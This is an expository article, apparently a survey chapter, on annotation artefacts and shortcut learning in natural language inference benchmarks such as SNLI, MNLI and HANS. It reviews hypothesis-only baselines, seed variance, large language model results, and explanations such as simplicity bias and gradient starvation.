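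Workers could easily write an entailed sentence by making the premise less specific, so that "dog" becomes "animal", "guitar" becomes "instrument" and an exact number becomes "at least three". For a neutral sentence, they often added a plausible detail, such as an adjective or a purpose. One worker turned a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks into "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For a contradiction, they could add "not" or "nobody", or say that the person was asleep, which rules out nearly any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

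The workers' instructions may have encouraged these habits. The example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers, though they did not test this with different instructions.

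Length was another clue, because added details make a sentence longer. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Deleting the affected examples would not solve the problem. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the entailment or neutral label instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the labels.

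### Full models on the hard items

To check whether models that receive both sentences also rely on the giveaways, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then trained three leading models on the ordinary training data, with both sentences, and scored them separately on each group.

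| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The gap of 20 to 30 points supports them, but it does not measure the reliance exactly. Even on hard items the models scored far above the one third expected from guessing, so they must have partly used the premise. Some hard items may also have wrong or debatable labels, which would lower any model's score. Without human scores on the same items, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from these labels.

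Pretraining in newer models reduced the gap between scores on the hard SNLI items and on the whole test, but did not close it. In *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), BERT scored 80.3% on the same hard items and 90.5% on the whole test. RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, scored 82.7% and 91.7%.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues also built a stricter set. They collected words and phrases that occur with one label in more than 80% of cases, then selected the items in which every such phrase points to a wrong label. One hypothesis reads "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." "No" points to contradiction and "his way" to neutral, but the premise describes a bare-chested man doing roughly this, so the correct label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on such items and 98.9% on those where the phrases point to the right label. Every item in the stricter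 set contains misleading phrases, so it measures the influence of giveaways more directly than a set that also includes items without any. Some later training methods used hypothesis-only models to try to reduce this influence.

### What a low partial-input score leaves open

Researchers soon began to use partial-input tests to vet new datasets, and some took a low score as proof that a dataset was difficult. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a low score doesn't prove this, because it rules out only the patterns that the tested model could find in the part of the input it received, and the dataset may still contain patterns that need both parts.

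They demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI in which they put one code word into each premise and another into each hypothesis. The combination of the two determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

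Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis fails to find the pattern. A model that sees both sentences can get every item right by memorising the nine combinations of code words, without understanding English.

Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. When they added one word, the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed. One of these was "The young boy is crying" with the added word "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because captions that mention a camera tend to describe people smiling at it. The usual hypothesis-only test had missed this pattern. Feng and colleagues regard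 such a word as useless to a person and therefore as an artefact. One could object that people do tend to smile at cameras, so part of the gain may reflect knowledge of the world, as with SPR.

They also cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected the wrong answers to fool a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, still solved it easily.

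SNLI also contains a simple pattern that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect, because detecting it requires comparing the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but in only 0.2% of other pairs. The word-matching heuristic from the judge-and-actor example depends on this kind of comparison.

### What a high partial-input score leaves open

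A high score from a hypothesis-only model shows that a dataset contains usable giveaways, but not that the full model uses them, because the two models are trained on different inputs. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compared this to a person learning a task from flawed examples. Someone who never sees the premise has to rely on giveaways, but someone who sees everything may still learn the task properly. Rudinger had also co-authored the study by Poliak and colleagues.

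To test this, they chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the premise described a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicted the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The new premise described the girl sitting on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed from it. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same label as before, which would now be wrong.

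RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data, was right on 76% to 90% of the edited items for five of the six possible label changes. A word-counting model given both sentences scored only 16% overall, so simple word cues in the new premises do not explain RoBERTa's success. Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results, 75% and 76%, on a related task in which an extra sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. They concluded that a strong hypothesis-only score is only a warning that models might ignore the premise.

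The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper claims somewhat more than their results support. RoBERTa's accuracy averaged about 73% over all 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, its accuracy was 42%. That figure has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from 50 items, but it is clearly lower than the others. RoBERTa evidently used the premise, but Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that the giveaways could still have misled it on some of the items it got wrong.

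Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, measured whether models use the premise without having to rewrite sentences by hand. They replaced each premise with one from another, randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the right label is neutral. For pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, they counted how often the swap changed its answer, which would never happen if the model ignored the premise.

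Models trained on MNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases, while those trained on RTE, an older NLI dataset, did so in 97% to 100%. Models also nearly always changed their answer on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, even though partial-input models did well on it. So a model does not always depend on the giveaways in its data.

Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because random pairs of photo captions are too often related. In a sample of 50 pairs, only 70% were neutral. Their poor results on MNLI do not directly conflict with Srikanth and Rudinger's better results on SNLI, because the two sets of results come from different data.

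Adding mismatched pairs to the training data raised one model's rate of changed answers on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%. Ordinary test accuracy therefore did not show whether a model often ignored the premise or almost never did. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only matches words would pass the swap test, because a randomly chosen premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

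They applied the same method to pictures, using the balanced version of VQA, in which each question has two images. One model changed its answer 65% of the time when they swapped the image and 90% of the time when they swapped the question. Some answers were right not to change, since "no" may be correct for both pictures, but a manual check found this in only 4 of 25 cases, too few to explain the whole difference. By their own measure, in which more changes mean more attention to the swapped part, these figures suggest that the model attended more to the text than to the image, although Elazar and colleagues interpreted them the opposite way. Balancing the dataset had apparently not made the image as important to the model as the question.

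### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Developers now compare language models largely on multiple-choice exams. The input-removal test for these exams is to delete the question and show only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran this test on 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

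Each model answered with and without writing out its reasoning first. When models saw the full question, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When they saw only the answer options, it did so in just 15, and longer reasoning added little.

The models' written reasoning also gives some evidence of how they chose. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 ARC examples from three models by the strategies they contained. Some used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. In another example, the hidden question was which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose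 the bottle and got the question wrong.

More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues argue that working out a question from its possible answers takes real knowledge, so success with the options alone does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the benchmark.

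This argument depends on a model's written reasoning being a fair guide to how it reaches its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. In one check, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. In another, the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options. They treat the reasoning as soft evidence, because such checks cannot prove that it describes the real cause of the choice. A model might also recognise a set of options from its training data and recall the question. No guessed question matched the original word for word, but a model could remember a question without repeating it exactly.

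*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into a procedure and applied it to 12 benchmarks. Three models are given only the answer options, and they choose an answer and guess the missing question. The procedure counts a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. A language model compares the two questions, and it agreed with human judges in 82% of cases. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. On SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations, 23% of the questions counted as having one.

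The low figure for TruthfulQA calls for some caution because the same study found 47% of the benchmark's questions online in nearly identical form. The models may have remembered some of the questions they seemed to infer, in which case the procedure would count memory as an acceptable strategy.

If models used these shortcuts even when they had the question, they would probably do better on questions that contain shortcuts. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found no such general advantage. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on questions with shortcuts and 77% on the others, although on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they did better on those with shortcuts. The comparison is rough because the two groups may also differ in difficulty or in how well the questions are written.

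## The HANS test of word-overlap rules, 2019

Hypothesis-only tests cannot detect word matching, so McCoy and colleagues tested for it directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which word matching gives the wrong answer on half of the items.

### Three versions of the heuristic

McCoy and colleagues distinguished three heuristics. A model following any of them predicts entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, but the heuristics differ in how those words must be arranged.

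| Heuristic | Answers "entails" if the hypothesis is | Supporting case | Contradicting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" → "The banker saw the actor" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
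| Constituent | a complete constituent of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit in a sentence, such as a clause. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. To keep the results separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that items for a broader heuristic did not also fit a narrower one.

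### Supporting and contradicting cases in the training data

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics from MNLI because its training set contains many more supporting cases than contradicting ones. Each row of the table includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Heuristic is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
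| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 pairs on which lexical overlap fails make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training examples. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about seven of them, so a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) also counted the lexical-overlap cases and found nearly the same numbers, 2,139 supporting and 241 contradicting.

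A model may learn little about word order even from the 261 cases. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second heuristic. It can answer "contradicts" whenever only the premise contains a negation, and use the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves only 128 cases, or about one in every 3,100 training examples. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

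McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would show the same imbalance. SNLI fits this conjecture, since full overlap is far more common among its entailed pairs than among its other pairs. The MNLI counts cover only pairs whose hypothesis adds no new words, so they don't show how much pairs with partial overlap also lead a model to predict entailment.

### Templates and controls

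McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS items from templates. One template has a premise of the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three heuristics has five types of supporting case and five types of contradicting case, with 1,000 items per type, for a total of 30,000.

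If the premise is "The student read the book", a model could reject the generated sentence "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without checking whether it follows from the premise. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose a vocabulary in which the nouns were all plausible subjects and objects of the verbs.

They also made sure the models had a chance to learn how each verb works. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can hardly learn this if it has never been trained on sentences with a clause after "believe". They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the items require.

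HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", but models trained on MNLI choose among three. McCoy and colleagues counted a prediction of either "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment". They got similar results when they added the probabilities of those two labels or merged the labels before training, so the conversion does not explain the models' low scores.

### Results for four models and for people

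The researchers trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the two sentences without information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence in order with a form of LSTM. SPINN combines words into phrases according to a parse, a description of the sentence's grammatical structure supplied with the input. The fourth model was BERT.

| Model | MNLI | Supporting: overlap | Supporting: subsequence | Supporting: constituent | Contradicting: overlap | Contradicting: subsequence | Contradicting: constituent |
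|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

In every category, the models were right on at least 93% of the cases that supported the heuristics and at most 16% of those that contradicted them. Guessing would give 50%. This is the pattern expected of models that use the heuristics.

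BERT's accuracy varied widely between types of sentence, which its averages do not show. It scored 39% on conjunctions such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped. Given a premise such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but scored 0% on "The lawyer danced", which does not follow either.

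Poor results could also mean that HANS is unreasonably hard, so McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to people. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for mistakes on simple control questions. In an earlier study, crowd workers had scored 92% on MNLI. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead readers. In an older experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

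The crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs. If they had relied on the heuristics, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs, as the models did. The difficulty of the sentences may explain some of the models' errors, but not why nearly all of them were on non-entailed pairs.

### Retraining with HANS-like examples

To test whether the same models could do better with different data, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. The new examples were of the same 30 types as HANS but repeated none of its items. After retraining, BERT scored 100% in all six categories, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the contradicting overlap cases, because it ignores word order and so cannot tell who visited whom. Accuracy on MNLI fell by 6.4 points for DA and 3.1 points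 for SPINN, while it rose by 0.3 points for BERT and ESIM.

The models might have done this by memorising the 30 types. In each of five further experiments, McCoy and colleagues left six types out of the added examples and then tested the models on those six. Some of BERT's results are below.

| Type left out | Correct label | BERT, MNLI only | BERT, with other types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
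| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" → "The lawyers advised the manager" | Entailed | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
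| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

The adverbs are the clearest success. The researchers left out both adverb types in the same experiment, and BERT still did well on both labels, so it must have used the difference between words like "probably" and "certainly". The 100% for "unless" is a weaker result, since BERT also rejected 97% of the "because" pairs. It had apparently stopped accepting clauses of this kind, whatever word introduced them.

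In separate experiments, the researchers left out each of the two passive types, so the added examples contained passives with only one label. BERT gave that label to the omitted passives as well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that when the added passives were all examples of non-entailment, BERT replaced one heuristic with another and learned to treat every passive premise as non-entailment.

Retraining also helped on a test from Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, which reverses comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". BERT's accuracy on contradicting cases rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues thought the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

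### Training data or model design

McCoy and colleagues argued that the failures were due in large part to the training data, not just the models' design. Their main evidence was that BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, even though it does well on subject-verb agreement and so has some information about which noun is the subject. They thought fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with the pretraining data, was unlikely to have removed that information. Instead, they thought BERT had not learned from MNLI that the information mattered for inference. The retraining experiment supports this view, because three of the four designs could learn the HANS items once the training data included similar ones.

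Zhang and Pavlick later produced the opposite effect. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on MNLI and then trained it further on artificial pairs. In one version, every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. The model's accuracy on the contradicting overlap cases in HANS fell towards zero. Artificial pairs that the researchers had not selected in this way did not consistently make the model worse.

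SPINN's results are evidence that design matters too. It had the same training data as DA and ESIM but scored 11% on the contradicting constituent cases, against their 3% and 1%. McCoy and colleagues inferred that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which a model with built-in sentence structure can use. But the advantage is small, and part of it comes from SPINN answering "entails" less often overall. Averaged over both labels, SPINN scored 52% on the constituent items and ESIM 50%. On the subsequence items, both averaged 51%. BERT did better than SPINN on two of the three heuristics, but it had also trained on far more text, so the difference could be due to design, data or both.

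Even with the same model and data, the 2019 scores depend partly on how long the researchers trained. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with the usual three passes through the data. Over ten runs, the model averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entails" for 94.7% of the items. They note that fine-tuning for more than ten passes significantly improved the HANS results.

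### Identical models with different random seeds

A figure such as BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects also depends on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

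The runs behaved almost the same on MNLI but differed widely on the contradicting cases in HANS. Their MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples on average.

| Contradicting cases | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
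| Lexical overlap, passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, all types | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all types | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The single BERT model in the first study was thus at the bottom of the range on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can produce many models that fit MNLI equally well but handle sentence structure differently, and that chance determines which one a run produces. They propose reducing this variation by giving models stronger built-in preferences among possible rules, or by training them on data that cover more constructions.

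One run scored 66% and another 0% after training on the same MNLI examples, so the data do not force a model to follow the overlap heuristic without exception. But no run learned the correct rule. Even the best was barely above chance on the overlap cases as a whole, and every run failed on passives. The seed seems to affect how strictly a model follows the heuristic in some constructions, while the failure on others is much the same in every run.

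Differences in pretraining add to the variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of repeated BERT training runs, compared pairs of models fine-tuned on MNLI. Pairs from the same pretraining run agreed on 88% of the contradicting HANS items, compared with 82% for pairs from different pretraining runs.

Recent work also shows large variation. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 9.5% on the contradicting overlap cases, with a spread of 9.8 points. A method for reducing reliance on heuristics raised the score to 54.3%, with a spread of 18.9 points. When results vary this much, a single run is weak evidence that one model or training method is better than another.

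### Larger language models

Later language models can attempt NLI without fine-tuning, given an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction with a few solved examples (few-shot). Size alone did not solve HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, scored 51.6% zero-shot and 73.2% few-shot.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes HANS items in its test collection, Shortcut Suite, and reports separate scores for the supporting and contradicting cases. The table gives zero-shot results for five of the eight models tested, rounded to whole percentages. Each pair of figures gives the supporting cases first.

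| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76% | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57% | 70% / 84% | 59% / 58% | 68% / 40% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 58% | 67% / 41% | 62% / 54% | 78% / 35% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54% | 99% / 42% | 100% / 6% | 96% / 1% |

GPT-4 got every contradicting overlap case right but missed about a quarter of the contradicting subsequence cases, while Gemini-Pro missed about half. In one explanation, Gemini-Pro wrote that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers" were syntactically identical. LLaMA2-Chat-13B had the same pattern as the 2019 models on two of the three heuristics. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally badly on supporting and contradicting subsequence cases, which suggests general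 difficulty with the task rather than reliance on the heuristic.

Three solved examples from MNLI made some models worse. On the contradicting constituent cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 40% to 9% and LLaMA2-Chat-70B from 35% to 2%, while both scored above 96% on the supporting cases. The examples may have encouraged the heuristic or simply made the models answer "entails" more often, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. Without solved examples, its accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on the contradicting constituent cases but fell from 74% to 61% on the contradicting subsequence cases.

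Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts. On the HANS items, the three LLaMA2 models fit this pattern when they received solved examples. Without examples, however, the 70-billion-weight model did much better than the 13-billion-weight one on subsequence and constituent cases that contradict the shortcut.

In 2025, Min, Yang and Wein reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. They did not give separate scores for supporting and contradicting cases, but half of HANS consists of supporting cases, so GPT-4o must have been right on at least 64% of the contradicting ones. When they added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, its HANS score rose to 87% but its MNLI score fell to 75%. They found that the additions exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made GPT-4o answer "no" more often.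 A model can therefore score higher on HANS by answering "no" more readily, without handling sentence structure any better.

Large models can still generalise poorly after fine-tuning on NLI data. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models more accurate on in-distribution tests but much less accurate on other NLI data. It also found that recent language models were substantially more robust than BERT-like models.

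These models do have some information about who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined four of them in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* and found attention heads (individual parts of the attention mechanism) that reliably captured it. But this information influenced the models' representations of sentences less than it influences people's.

Small models still score near 50% on HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports scores of 50% to 57% for models with up to 32 billion weights after training on only 32 SNLI examples. Some of these models were also close to chance on SNLI itself, so they may not have learned the task at all. An overall score near 50% is hard to interpret because a model that guesses and one that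 follows the heuristic perfectly both get 50%. The contradicting half is therefore more informative, and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses it as the main measure of reliance on heuristics.

### Public test items

HANS has been online since 2019, so its items may be in the pretraining data of later models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked this for two models they had trained with the same design as Meta's Llama 3. They searched the pretraining data for sequences of eight tokens (words or word pieces) that also occur in HANS. They found few or none, so memorisation of exact items is unlikely to explain those models' scores. The check does not cover GPT-4 or GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not published, and it could miss reworded items built from the same templates.

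Training on items similar to those in HANS could be enough to raise a model's score. In the retraining experiment, BERT scored 100% on HANS without seeing its exact items, but it still failed on some constructions when the researchers left those constructions out of the added examples. If a newer model has trained on HANS-like pairs, its score may be a poor guide to how it handles sentences that the templates do not cover. Newer results are also scarce. Madaan and colleagues found that, among major language model releases up to 2024, only the GPT-3 paper reported any NLI score.

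## Why training favours rules for common cases

McCoy and colleagues traced much of BERT's failure on HANS to its training data, because BERT could learn to handle HANS items when trained on similar ones. The original training data, MNLI, did contain some cases that contradicted the heuristic, but they made up fewer than one in a thousand examples. Training penalises a model for every such case it gets wrong, yet models often keep using the heuristic. From about 2020, researchers proposed several explanations for this.

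### What the training loss rewards

Most classifiers learn by reducing a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For a single example,

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct label).

The loss is zero if the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

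Take a task with two equally common labels and a heuristic that is right on 95% of examples. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If it follows the heuristic with 95% confidence, its average loss is

0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) = 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199.

The heuristic has removed 71% of the loss. About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of examples that contradict the heuristic, each of which adds nearly 60 times as much loss as a supporting example. Greater confidence in the heuristic would increase the loss, to 0.240 at 99%. To get the loss much below 0.199, the model has to learn either the real rule or the exceptions.

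The early part of this process is well documented for language models. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) reviews work which found that models pick up shortcuts mostly in the first training iterations, because concentrating on the most frequent words reduces the loss quickly. It is harder to explain why models so often fail to learn the real rule from the remaining loss, most of which comes from cases that contradict the shortcut.

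### Simplicity bias

Training may favour a heuristic because it is simpler than the real rule. Researchers had used simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first, to explain why neural networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that this bias can also make them do worse.

Each example in the artificial data was a list of 50 numbers. A number counted as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight cuts to predict the label from it. A "linear" number needs one cut, because positive values go with one label and negative values with the other. In a "7-slab" number, the two labels alternate over seven bands of values, so a model needs six cuts.

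In the experiment closest to the calculation above, the linear number predicted the right label for 95% of examples, and each of the other numbers, all 7-slabs, predicted it for 100%. Small networks trained on these data scored 94% to 95% on new examples. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the linear number between examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were relying on that number alone. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the linear number, so their errors were not due to a lack of data or capacity. Tuning training settings such as the learning rate did not help.

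These networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on their own training examples. A rule that is right 95% of the time cannot reach that accuracy, so the networks must have fitted most of the exceptions separately. Fitting them this way removes much of the remaining loss without using the better rule.

Each image in a second dataset combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. When trained only on the photographs, one of the four distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

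These results come from data designed to contain one very simple feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesised that spurious features in real data are also simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because "features" are hard to define in natural ones. They rigorously defined simplicity bias and established that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than BERT.

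The preference for simple rules is separate from the preference for common cases. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can worsen performance on a group of examples that the model finds more complex than another, even when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. Balancing the cases that support and contradict a simple rule may therefore not be enough if the real rule is much harder to learn.

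### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which rule a network learns first, but it doesn't by itself explain why the network fails to learn the second rule later. One proposed explanation is gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early uses up most of the gradient, the set of directions and amounts by which training adjusts the weights.

The 95% example shows the effect. Suppose a model adds up evidence from two features, the heuristic and the real rule. With cross-entropy loss, the strength with which an example pushes the model towards the correct label is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that label. At the start, this is 0.5 for every example. Once the model follows the heuristic with 95% confidence, it is 0.05 for supporting cases and 0.95 for contradicting ones, and the average push towards the real rule is

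0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

The signal for the real rule has fallen by about four fifths, even though that rule is right on every example. The model would still learn the real rule eventually if the two features were equally easy to use, but if the real rule is already slow to learn, the weaker signal slows learning further.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case in which frequency is the cause. One feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some of them, and learning the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. They proved, for a simplified network with two interacting features, that

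dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. In other words, making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one.

Their simplest demonstration used two classes of points in a plane, separated by a curved boundary. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, a network with 500 hidden units classified the points by horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

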